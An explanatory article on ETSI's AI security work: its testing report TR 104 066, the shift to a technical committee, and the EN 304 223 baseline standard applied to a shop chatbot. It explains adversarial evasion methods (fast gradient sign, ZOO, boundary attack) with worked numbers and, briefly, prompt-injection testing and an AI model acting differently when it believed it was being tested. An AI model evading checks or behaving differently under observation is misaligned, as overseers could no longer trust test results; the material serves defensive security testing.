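When the Problem Statement came out in January 2021, the group's chair, Alex Leadbeater, expected the "first security-testing specification" by the end of that year's second or third quarter, according to the trade article *ETSI Unveils First AI Security Standard Blueprint*. The group published its reports on mitigation, data and the ontology within about a year of that forecast. But in February 2024, *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, by the committee's chair, Cadzow (2024), still listed SAI-003 as a draft. The committee planned to finish it with another ETSI committee, which works on testing methods. It published SAI-003 that July as a Technical Report, not the specification Leadbeater had forecast.

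The newest of the report's 43 references dates from June 2021, so most of the text may be about as old as Leadbeater's forecast. ETSI does not explain the delay.

In 2019 ETSI planned for the report to cover five topics: testing approaches, test data, ways to judge results, criteria for sufficient testing, and test goals for each security property. The published report leaves out test data and test goals. It also doesn't cite the AI Threat Ontology, although ETSI had intended to test for the threats listed there.

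### Why ordinary testing does not carry over

Testing and correction work less well for the face-recognition model than for the bank's rule that five failed logins lock an account. A tester can check the rule by entering five wrong passwords and seeing whether the account locks. If it doesn't, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it.

A test oracle is whatever testers use to determine the right answer. For a photograph of a known customer, the label is the oracle. But testers also need to try pictures that nobody has labelled, and some have no clear answer. For example, people could disagree about whether the model should accept a blurred picture of a customer in sunglasses. ETSI calls this difficulty the oracle problem.

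The second difficulty is that the model's behaviour comes from its learned parameters, or weights. The program performs much the same calculations for every face, so running all of its code proves little. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the models they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units of a neural network. Engineers also cannot correct one wrong answer by editing a line of code. They usually have to retrain the model, which may introduce new errors.

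ETSI adds that a system that keeps learning can later give a different answer to the same input, so an earlier test result may no longer tell engineers much about it. According to the report's introduction, engineers should also test the training data, but none of the techniques the report goes on to describe does this.

### What the techniques vary and compare

ETSI sorts the techniques into mutation testing, differential testing and adversarial attacks. It uses "mutation testing" for techniques that alter inputs, including fuzzing and metamorphic testing. Software engineers normally use the term for planting faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them.

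| Technique | What testers vary | What they compare | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A picture, by adding random noise | The network's activity with its activity on earlier inputs | A calculation error |
| Metamorphic testing | A picture, in a way that should have a known effect | The results before and after | The results break the expected relation |
| Differential testing | A picture given to two systems | The two systems' results | They disagree |
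| Adversarial attacks | A picture, by a small calculated change | The result with the original picture's correct label | The model gives a wrong answer |

**Fuzzing** keeps the altered inputs that put the network in a new state and alters them again. The failure it looks for may be a result that is "not a number", which a computer can produce by dividing zero by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, every test of whether such a value is above or below another number comes out false. If the bank's code refuses logins that score below 0.9, it would therefore accept a login whose score is "not a number".

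**Metamorphic testing** avoids the oracle problem by checking a relation between results. In ETSI's example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but it must equal the sine of 1.3 + 2π. The bank could require that slightly brightening a photograph never changes whether the account opens. A model that rejects every applicant would pass, because the test checks only consistency.

Finding a valid relation can also be hard. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) suggests that flipping a picture of a handwritten digit should not change the model's answer. But a flipped 2 can look like a 5, so this test could fail a model that reads digits correctly.

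**Differential testing** uses a second system as a substitute oracle. Pei and colleagues start with a picture that independently trained models classify in the same way, such as a red car. They compute how each pixel affects the models' results, then repeatedly adjust the picture so that one model stays confident that it shows a car while another becomes less confident. The adjustments also aim to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. One self-driving system correctly steered left in a road scene, but steered right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The method found thousands of errors in 15 models, averaging about one per second on a laptop.

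However, comparing two systems can miss a fault they share. If the bank and a competitor bought the same poisoned photographs, both models might accept anyone with the yellow sticker, and the comparison would show no difference.

### Nineteen ways to fool a model

Adversarial attacks take up more of the report than the other techniques. ETSI describes 19 methods, of which 12 need full knowledge of the model and seven need only its answers. One of the simplest is the fast gradient sign method:

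x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

As in the formula for adversarial training, x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇L shows how changing each pixel affects the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. For example, if three pixels have values of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.20 and gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, an ε of 0.01 changes their values to 0.41, 0.69 and 0.21.

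Testers who can only query the model can still estimate the gradient. In the ZOO method, they make one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compare the model's two scores. If the scores are 0.31 and 0.29 and the two values of the pixel differ by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is (0.31 − 0.29) ÷ 0.02 = 1. A full gradient for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take 20,000 queries, two per pixel, so ZOO works on a few pixels at a time. The boundary attack uses only the model's answers, not its scores. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the model gets wrong and moves it back towards the original as long as the answer stays wrong.

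Methods also differ in how they measure the size of a change to an image. Some count the altered pixels, some take the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and some take the largest change to any pixel. Patterned spectacles alter few pixels but change some of them a lot. The fast gradient sign method limits how much any pixel can change, so a bank that tests only with that method has not tested for the spectacles.

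The limit also determines whether a model can pass a test. ETSI writes that the Carlini/Wagner attack always succeeds because it has no upper bound on the change. If so, every model fails, and the useful result is the size of the change needed.

All 19 methods test for evasion. ETSI describes no test for poisoned data, backdoors, model extraction or model inversion, even though the group's other reports treat these as major threats.

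### Counting active neurons

Since running all the code proves little, researchers have tried to measure how much of the network a set of tests uses. The simplest measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Here are the outputs of five neurons for three pictures:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
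| Picture 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture 3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, picture 1 activates A and C, so coverage is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Picture 2 adds B, which raises coverage to 60%, and picture 3 adds D, which raises it to 80%. The testers would then look for a picture that activates E.

ETSI gets this formula wrong. Its definition, which it attributes to Pei and colleagues, counts only neurons that exceed the threshold in every test. In the example only A does, so coverage would fall from 40% after the first picture to 20% after the second. Under that formula, no additional test could raise coverage.

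ETSI also describes finer measures. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If neuron A ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 4, its outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reach two of the four sections. Boundary coverage counts the neurons whose outputs fall outside their training range during the tests, and top-k coverage counts those that are ever among the k most active in their layer. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's activity on a new input differs from its activity on the training data.

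### Does coverage predict faults?

The case for neuron coverage relies on an analogy with ordinary software, where a test cannot reveal a faulty line that it never runs. But a neuron differs from a line of code, and it can be active in thousands of correct answers and still contribute to a wrong one.

ETSI warns against relying on coverage alone. It cites *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which compared coverage with measures of how well models resist small changes to their inputs. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between neuron coverage and one of these measures was between −0.16 and −0.29, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

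That study is about the robustness of models, not the number of faults that tests find. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of that number. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that searches guided by coverage are less effective at finding defects than searches guided by gradients. It also found that retraining with gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found, so the two methods may reveal different problems.

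*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan and colleagues, 2021) proposed NLC, a measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, and reported that it correlated strongly with tests' ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the measure and the evidence. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests.

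Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42%. Two of the critics helped to create a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

On balance, coverage is useful for noticing that a set of tests is too uniform. It is weak evidence that a model is secure.

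### When to stop

ETSI therefore suggests that testers stop when the model meets a robustness goal set in advance. One measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. If the constant is 2 and an attacker can change the picture by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.2. A stranger who scores 0.05 then cannot score above 0.25, far below the 0.9 the bank requires.

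This is a guarantee where engineers can calculate it, but ETSI notes that the calculation may be infeasible. An alternative, the CLEVER score, uses samples to estimate the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, so an attacker may find a smaller change that also works. ETSI also defines robustness around a single input and across all inputs, but says the second may be impossible to compute for large networks.

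Each of these measures needs to be paired with a check on accuracy, because a model that gives every face a score of 0 has the best possible Lipschitz constant. ETSI doesn't suggest target values, so two banks could follow the report and stop testing at very different levels of security.

### The testing committee's broader method

The committee limited its report to single machine-learning components. TR 103 910, a 90-page report from February 2025 by ETSI's Technical Committee Methods for Testing and Specification, covers the rest of the system. It describes testing from planning to reporting, including tests of the training data, the training process, the assembled system and the system in operation. It refers readers to TR 104 066 for details of adversarial attacks.

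The testing committee does not automatically count a model's wrong answer as a failure, because the rest of the system may correct it. An error that looks harmless can also cause serious damage later in the system. The bank would therefore test the camera, the model, the threshold and the code that opens the account together.

The testing committee also proposes weighting each test by how often its situation occurs in use. Suppose the bank runs three tests: daylight (60% of logins), indoor light (39.9%) and a yellow sticker on the cheek (0.1%). If only the sticker test fails, the unweighted failure rate is one in three, but the weighted rate is 0.1%. The weighted rate is reasonable for estimating how often honest customers will have trouble, but it is the wrong measure for security because an attacker who knows about the backdoor will wear the sticker every time.

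According to ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group*, the testing committee has also written guidance on documenting AI systems (TR 104 119) and a method for auditing them continuously (TS 104 008). It plans to use AI to generate tests and test data, and to support the assessment of general-purpose AI.

### Language models and agents

TR 104 066 does not mention language models, prompt injection or agents, although it came out 20 months after ChatGPT. Some of its coverage measures can still be used on language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. When they altered texts, the changes that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than those that did not. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety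 and 30 of 33 for another. The newest model in the study dates from 2023 and is far smaller than today's leading models, for which the measures would need much more computation.

Other ideas in the report adapt better. A company could test its email assistant with the metamorphic relation that adding hidden instructions to a message should not change what the assistant does with the inbox. The oracle problem is easier for such actions than for blurred faces. The assistant might word its summary in many acceptable ways, but the company can check a log to see whether it forwarded the inbox to a stranger.

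Repeating tests matters more than the report suggests. ETSI attributes changing answers to systems that keep learning, but language models often generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary even when their parameters stay the same. If an injected instruction works 5% of the time, a single test will miss it 19 times out of 20. Testers would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. ETSI gives no advice on how many times to repeat a test.

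ETSI also considers a database of adversarial examples worth building, because an input that fools one model often fools others. Reusing examples saves effort, but a fixed collection is a weak test of a defence because real attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* used adaptive attacks of this kind.

The restriction to components is the bigger problem for agents. Testing the model alone would not have found the open internet connection behind the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. ETSI warns that developers must not design a system to recognise test inputs and behave differently, but an agent can do something similar without being designed to. Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its targets were real, so its behaviour depended partly on whether it believed it was in a test.

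## From industry group to technical committee in 2023

ETSI closed its group in late 2023, while it was still working on its security testing report, and passed the group's work to a new technical committee. The committee kept the group's chair and many of its projects but operates under different rules.

### Why the group closed

The group's first two-year term began with its first meeting on 23 October 2019, and its second ran until October 2023. On 17 October 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that the second term would end that quarter and that the group had suggested closing and moving its work to a committee.

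The group could have asked ETSI's Director-General for a third term, but ETSI said it chose a committee because industry specification groups cannot work on anything covered by a standardisation request from the European Commission. A committee could contribute to such requests directly. ETSI (2023) expected they might support the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, and NIS2, a directive on the security of important services. This was optimistic for the AI Act, since the Commission had addressed its draft request of December 2022 to CEN and CENELEC, as the news site ActuIA reported.

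ETSI does not explain this bar in its Directives. One likely reason is that the founders of an industry group choose its voting rules, whereas EU law calls for balanced representation of interests in European standards, including those of small companies and consumers.

The group had been preparing for the AI Act since at least February 2023, when it elected Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications, one of its founding members, as chair. According to ETSI (2023), he wanted the group to become the EU's centre of excellence for securing AI and to deal with the challenges the coming Act posed for standards.

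At its first meeting, on 4 December 2023, the committee elected Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items, ETSI's term for standardisation projects (ETSI, 2023). In February 2024, Cadzow listed nine projects inherited from the industry group and three new ones: a survey of organisations working on AI security, a set of critical security controls for AI, and a comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's work to find gaps.

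### Two sets of rules

The table compares the two kinds of body under the Directives that ETSI had in force when the committee started.

| | Industry specification group | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Up to two years, with extensions | No fixed limit |
| Who creates and closes it | The Director-General | ETSI's Board |
| Who may take part | ETSI members; non-members who sign an agreement, without a vote | ETSI members; others only as temporary guests |
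| How it approves documents | By rules that its founders chose | By consensus or 71% of weighted votes; countries vote on European Standards |
| Document types | Group Reports and Group Specifications | Technical Reports, Technical Specifications, European Standards and some others |
| Commission requests | Barred | Allowed |

Since the group could already publish specifications, it did not need to become a committee in order to write "shall".

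The change made it harder for outsiders to take part, which is a drawback in a field where universities and AI companies do much of the research. A university or AI company that didn't belong to ETSI could join the industry group's discussions, perhaps for a fee. In a committee, it can attend only as a guest and contribute documents only for information. After three meetings or six months, whichever comes first, it has to become a member.

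Members that pay more into ETSI's budget have more votes in a committee. If a proposal gets less than 71% of the vote, ETSI recounts only the votes of full members, which are from Europe, and leaves out associate members, which are from elsewhere. For example, full members might cast 80 of 100 weighted votes and associate members the other 20. A proposal with 60 votes from full members and 8 from associate members would fail the first count with 68% but pass the recount with 75%. Associate members cannot vote on European Standards or on documents that answer a Commission request.

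The Board can also interrupt the approval of a committee's draft report or specification if another ETSI committee has a substantial objection and the two cannot settle it. With a Group Report, only the group itself could interrupt the approval.

### Who decides on standards the EU requests

The committee gained access to Commission requests just after the EU had reduced companies' say over them. Since 9 July 2023, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has reserved these decisions for national standardisation bodies:

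- whether to accept or refuse a request;
- whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule. At ETSI, a committee normally adopts its own projects. If a project answers a Commission request, the committee can only propose it, and the national bodies decide in a ten-day vote. They later have 90 days to consult, comment and vote on the finished draft. If anyone consulted sends a technical comment, ETSI disregards the result of the vote and the committee has to deal with the comment first.

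According to ETSI's *NSOs Guide*, only the bodies of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) count. Britain is not in the area, although BT and the National Cyber Security Centre helped found the group.

EU lawmakers welcomed the standards organisations' growing cooperation with international stakeholders, but justified the rule by saying that decisions on requested standards should take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), economists at the think tank ECIPE, describe the motive more bluntly as a belief that decision-making at CEN, CENELEC and ETSI favours multinationals from outside the EU. They think the rule could damage a successful system. ECIPE's *In Support of Market-Driven Standards* argues that the Commission should instead help more European companies take part.

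The belief is easy to understand in ETSI's case, because companies are members in their own right and the biggest contributors have the most votes. Telefónica has been the only one of the AI group's five founders with headquarters in the EU since Britain left in 2020. This doesn't show that the others steered the group against European interests, and they had little to gain from doing so because the group's reports set no requirements.

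The rule also leaves companies considerable influence, because they still draft the text. National bodies can comment on a draft or reject it, but the committee writes the revision.

None of this applies to documents the committee writes on its own initiative. In a September 2025 notice listed by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the committee reported that EN 304 223 was going through ETSI's approval process for standards the Commission has not requested. Countries vote on those standards too.

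### What ENISA's study found missing

In March 2023 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a study of the standards available for AI security. Cadzow, one of its three authors, had become chair of ETSI's industry group a month earlier, so the study is not an independent judgement of ETSI's work. It makes only modest claims for that work, however, and describes the group as a "pre-standardisation" body.

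*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) assumes that AI is essentially software. General standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management therefore cover some of the risks, if someone explains how to apply them. For example, a quality standard may contain measures against data manipulation without mentioning that they also help against data poisoning.

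But these standards set requirements for organisations, not for individual AI systems. The bank in the earlier examples could meet both standards and still run a login model that gives a stranger with a yellow sticker on their cheek access to any account.

The study identified several gaps:

- **Traceability.** Companies combine data from many sources with components made by others, and standards did not fully cover how to track all of these over a system's life.
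- **Metrics and testing.** Machine-learning models always make some mistakes and accept too many possible inputs to test them all. Standards lacked adequate metrics and testing procedures, which could also help users notice an attack.
- **Unsettled research.** Defences against evasion and poisoning were still changing too much to standardise fully. Systems that keep learning in use were especially difficult, because someone would have to keep checking their new training data.
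- **Assessors' skills.** No standard adequately described what the people who audit, test and certify AI systems need to know about cybersecurity.

The paper is inconsistent about traceability. Its analysis states that standards do not fully address it, but its conclusions state that various standards and drafts cover it well and that the problem is largely one of practice. Another standard would not help much if companies ignore the existing ones.

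The lack of settled research was the most awkward gap for the AI Act, because the draft required high-risk systems to include measures against poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Companies could therefore face a legal duty with no agreed way to meet it.

Bezombes and colleagues also recommended a common terminology and warned CEN, CENELEC and ETSI against "negative competition". One survey had already found more than 250 documents on AI standards, and the organisations producing them were not coordinating well. Seven months later ETSI announced its own committee on AI security, although CEN and CENELEC already had a joint committee on AI. By February 2024 ETSI's committee had written to the joint committee and to ENISA to propose working together.

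### Nine reports and their successors

ETSI's rules require a committee revising a report from a group that has closed to treat the full old text as a "stable draft", meaning one that needs no major technical changes. This helps explain why most new editions differ little from the old ones. The committee can choose a new document type, and the old report stays available unless the committee withdraws it.

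| Subject | Group Report | Successor | Status of successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem Statement | December 2020 | TR 104 221, January 2025 | Informative |
| Mitigation strategies | March 2021 | TR 104 222, July 2024 | Informative |
| Data supply chain | August 2021 | TR 104 048, January 2025 | Informative |
| Threat ontology | January 2022 | TS 104 050, March 2025 | Specification |
| Role of hardware | By March 2023 | None listed by May 2025 | Technical Report planned |
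| Manipulated identity media | 2023 | TR 104 062, July 2024 | Informative |
| Explicability and transparency | Announced July 2023 | TS 104 224, by May 2025 | Specification |
| Computing platforms | Announced July 2023 | TS 104 033, in preparation in May 2025 | Specification |
| Proofs of concept | Announced July 2023 | TR 104 067, April 2024 | Informative |

TelecomTV's *ETSI releases three Reports on Securing Artificial Intelligence* describes the reports of July 2023. They cover explaining AI decisions, the security of the platforms that AI runs on, and how several partners can demonstrate a technique together. Another report, on identity media, covers faked images, video and voices.

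The committee thus chose specifications for three of the nine subjects and left five as informative reports. It also completed five drafts from the group as Technical Reports, on testing, privacy, traceability, AI systems that work together, and the use of AI in telecommunications. Two of them, on traceability and testing, cover gaps identified in ENISA's study but set no requirements. In May 2025 the committee was considering a specification on privacy, which would include ways to prevent anyone from recovering data removed from an AI system.

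At its first meeting in December 2023, the committee planned the computing platform framework as its first specification and the ontology as its second. ETSI said that documents would follow "in the next few months". But *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) listed nine documents for the period to January 2025, and all were Technical Reports. The first specifications came out in early 2025. By 8 May, the committee had published the ontology (dated March), a specification on explicability, and TS 104 223, the forerunner of EN 304 223. It had not yet finished the computing platform framework.

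Alex Leadbeater, the group's first chair, had expected a testing specification by autumn 2021. The first specification on any AI security subject appeared about three and a half years later. The group's caution about a young field probably explains the delay better than its rules do. TS 104 223 grew out of a British code of practice rather than any of the group's reports.

### The fourth aim

The committee kept the group's three aims of securing AI, guarding against threats from it and using it for defence. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* lists a fourth aim, which covers the "societal security and safety aspects" of using AI.

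In February 2023, before the committee was formed, ETSI (2023) explained that the "S" in the group's abbreviation, SAI, could also stand for "safe", "societal" and "suitable". But under the Directives, industry groups "should not" deal with issues such as health, safety and the public interest. This is only a recommendation, so the group could discuss such issues, but adopting them as a formal aim would have gone against it. Committees have no such restriction, though ETSI did not mention this as a reason for the change to a committee.

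In its October announcement, ETSI said that the work on society would focus on at-risk populations, such as people targeted with AI-generated content. Suppose a fraudster imitates a grandchild's voice on the telephone and persuades an elderly customer to log in to a bank's app by face recognition and send money. Protecting the face-recognition model more strongly would not prevent the fraud, because nobody has attacked the model and it correctly identifies the customer.

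The aim of mitigating against AI arguably covers this case already, since the fraudster uses AI as a weapon. The fourth aim adds a focus on who is most likely to be harmed, and it can also cover accidents that involve no attack.

Cadzow does not extend the aim to ethics. In his February 2024 presentation, he pointed out that ETSI expects every requirement to be unambiguous and testable, and he doubted that anyone could write such a requirement for ethics. He gave the example of an AI system that runs a milking shed. If it applied human ethics to cows, it might refuse to work, and people have never agreed on whether refusing would be right.

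Requirements about society face a similar difficulty. "The bank shall protect vulnerable customers" is too vague to test. "The bank shall delay the first large payment to a new recipient by 24 hours" is testable once the bank has defined "large", but it covers only one kind of harm. A standard could also require the bank to assess and document the risks to elderly customers, which an auditor can check without settling any ethical dispute. Cadzow's argument therefore applies to a requirement to be ethical, but not to a requirement to carry out an ethical review. The committee has not always written testable requirements either, since its ontology requires analysts to "consider" AI.

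Two projects on Cadzow's list of May 2025 fit the fourth aim. One was a report on preventing harm from generative AI, including deepfakes, spam, disinformation and false statements that language models generate. It would describe ways to detect, report and remove harmful content. The other, still a proposal, was about functional safety, meaning how developers keep a product that contains AI safe in use. The committee planned both as Technical Reports, so neither would set requirements.

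## The European Standard on baseline AI security, EN 304 223

Unlike those two planned reports, EN 304 223 sets requirements. It has 72 provisions for companies that build AI systems, run them or control their data, and 49 of the provisions contain the word "shall". Its 13 principles come from a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025, eleven months before the standard.

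### From British guidelines to a European vote

The code goes back to guidelines for secure AI development by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the group's founders, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published the guidelines that November. They are mainly for companies that build on hosted models or use outside models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

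The UK government based its draft code on these guidelines, according to *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, an article by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. The government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out a plan for a voluntary code, followed by a global technical standard based on it. The technology department, DSIT, consulted on the plan from May to August 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that it chose ETSI for the standard because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

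DSIT received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan. However, most of the members who contributed to the response by the trade association techUK (2024) saw no need for a new national code. Of the 72 respondents that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and only 7%, about five organisations, in the rest of Europe.

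DSIT revised the code after the consultation. It added a 13th principle, on disposing of data and models, and replaced the term "data controller", which has its own meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It removed specific time periods from the duties on staff training. It also cut most of the detail on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, partly because there was no agreed international framework for it. DSIT changed "should" to "shall" for publishing cryptographic hashes of model components, and "shall" to "should" for making sure that a company can restore a working version of its system. DSIT reported that it had also made the continuous monitoring of infrastructure a "shall", but in ETSI's text it is a "should".

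The government took the code to ETSI along with an implementation guide it had commissioned from the software company Kainos. ETSI (2025) announced the resulting specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) followed a month later and gives examples for each provision.

National standards organisations then had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to consult and vote on turning the specification into a European Standard. ETSI adopted the standard on the last day of the vote and published it that month as version 2.1.1. The national organisations had until 31 March 2026 to announce it, and until 30 September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026. That month Wired-GOV, a British site for government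 news, reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard.

### What changed between April and December

All 72 provisions read the same in ETSI's specification as in the European Standard, so three months of national consultation did not change them.

The main change was to the references. In the specification, ETSI had listed 21 documents as normative, or necessary for applying the text. They included ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, an Amazon white paper, a 2022 NIST draft and the final version that replaced it, and the beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Some of these were unsuitable as normative references, because a company could not tell what it was supposed to do with, for example, OpenAI's internal policy. The European Standard has no normative references, and ETSI moved all 21 documents to the list of optional reading.

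The other changes are smaller. ETSI added a reference to TS 104 216, its specification for assessing whether a company complies. It moved the outline of the five lifecycle phases from the scope to the introduction, and renamed the chapter on roles from "Audience" to "Stakeholders". It also dropped a sentence from the legal notice disclaiming any warranty that the document was "technically accurate or sufficient", though this may only reflect a change in the notice ETSI prints in all its documents.

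### Five phases and 72 provisions

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as functionality | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
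| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

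Four of the 49 provisions with "shall" also contain a recommendation. For example, a company "shall" investigate an outside supplier and "should" make sure that the supplier follows the standard.

Most of the standard's requirements concern planning, documentation and the protection of assets. The three principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring have only four requirements between them, along with 11 recommendations. ETSI is therefore stricter about how a company prepares for attacks than about how it checks whether those preparations worked.

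ETSI defines five roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator deploys or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls data permissions and data integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and Affected Entities are other people and technologies. One organisation can have several roles, which is likely for anyone who builds on a bought-in model.

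### A shop's customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop buys access to a language model through an API. Its engineers write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. They also connect the model to the order system so the assistant can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. The model runs on the model company's computers. ETSI's guide applies the provisions to a similar "Chatbot App". In one version, a small retailer's chatbot helps customers track their orders.

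The model company is a Developer because it created the model. The shop is also a Developer because it built a system around the model, and it is a System Operator because it runs that system. The shop is the Data Custodian for its order records, and the model company is probably the Data Custodian for much of the training data.

**As a Developer**, the shop must first write down the problem the assistant is meant to solve, the security risks and how the shop will reduce them (provision 5.1.2-1). The guide suggests asking at this point whether a simpler program would do. For tracking orders it might, since users can't manipulate a web page through conversation if it only has a box for the order number.

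If the shop goes ahead, it has to assess the risks of the bought-in model (5.1.2-4) and investigate the seller (5.1.2-7), for instance by asking for evidence that the seller follows ETSI's specification. The shop also has to work out how attackers might harm the system (5.1.3-1) and manage the risks of functions it doesn't need (5.1.3-1.2). If the model can also process pictures and speech, the guide suggests blocking both. The shop needs a separate environment for development (5.2.2-3), where the guide recommends using made-up data. Before release, it has to test the assistant as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1).

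The most valuable provision for this shop is 5.1.2-6, which applies to both Developers and System Operators. They may give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and they must assess the risk of each permission. The guide suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them. For example, an order system might let a connected program read and change every order, but the assistant needs access only to the logged-in customer's orders.

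Refunds are harder, because if the shop decides that they are part of the assistant's job, permission to issue them satisfies the provision whatever the amount, as long as somebody has assessed the risk. The guide's advice on human oversight is more useful here. It suggests letting people cancel low-impact actions, such as appointments, and requiring an employee's approval in advance for risky ones. The shop could let the assistant issue refunds of up to €30 on its own and pass larger ones to an employee for approval. But ETSI only recommends building in human oversight (5.1.4-1). It requires technical measures to support oversight only where a company has chosen oversight as a way to control a risk (5.1.4-3).

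The model company has its own duties as a Developer. It has to defend its API against attacks, for example by limiting how fast customers can send queries (5.2.2-2). It also has to tell the shop about threats it cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) and provide security updates where possible (5.4.1-1).

**As a System Operator**, the shop has to test the assistant before deployment with the Developer's support (5.2.5-2) and re-run evaluations of the model it intends to use (5.2.3-3). Under the guide, a chatbot's owner can consult other people's evaluations instead of running its own. The shop also has to adapt its disaster recovery plan to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3) and prepare and test an incident plan (5.2.2-5). In the guide's example, the company can switch to a second model provider if the first fails, or fall back on prewritten messages.

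The shop has to tell customers how it uses and stores their data (5.3.1-1) and what the assistant's limits are (5.3.1-2.1). It also has to log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1).

The shop has to tell customers before it updates the model (5.2.3-4), and the guide suggests a month's notice. Its ability to do this depends on the model company, which decides when to replace the model. ETSI requires the company to notify the shop of security updates, but only recommends that it help the shop respond to other changes (5.4.1-3). A careful shop would put a notice period in its contract with the company.

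**As a Data Custodian**, the shop must make sure the assistant's use suits the sensitivity of the data (5.1.2-5). It must keep an inventory of its assets (5.2.1-1), track and secure them (5.2.1-2), protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4), and check and clean data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1). When the shop retires the assistant, it must take part in the process as Data Custodian and securely delete the relevant data and settings (5.5.1-2).

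The first of these duties, provision 5.1.2-5, concerns the sensitivity of the data that a system "was trained on". The model in this example was not trained on the shop's orders, because the assistant looks them up when a customer asks. Read literally, the provision does not cover the most sensitive data in the example. The guide fills this gap by having the Data Custodian review the chatbot's purpose and who has access to what.

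Those five provisions are also the only ones that give Data Custodians a duty by name. ETSI lists Data Custodians among the parties responsible for the principle on securing the supply chain, but none of its six provisions mentions them.

### What ETSI only recommends

The shop could ignore all of the following and still meet every "shall":

- **Independent testers (5.2.5-2.1).** The shop has to test its assistant, but its own engineers can do it.
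- **Reading the logs (5.4.2-2).** The shop has to keep logs, but ETSI only recommends analysing them for signs of an attack.
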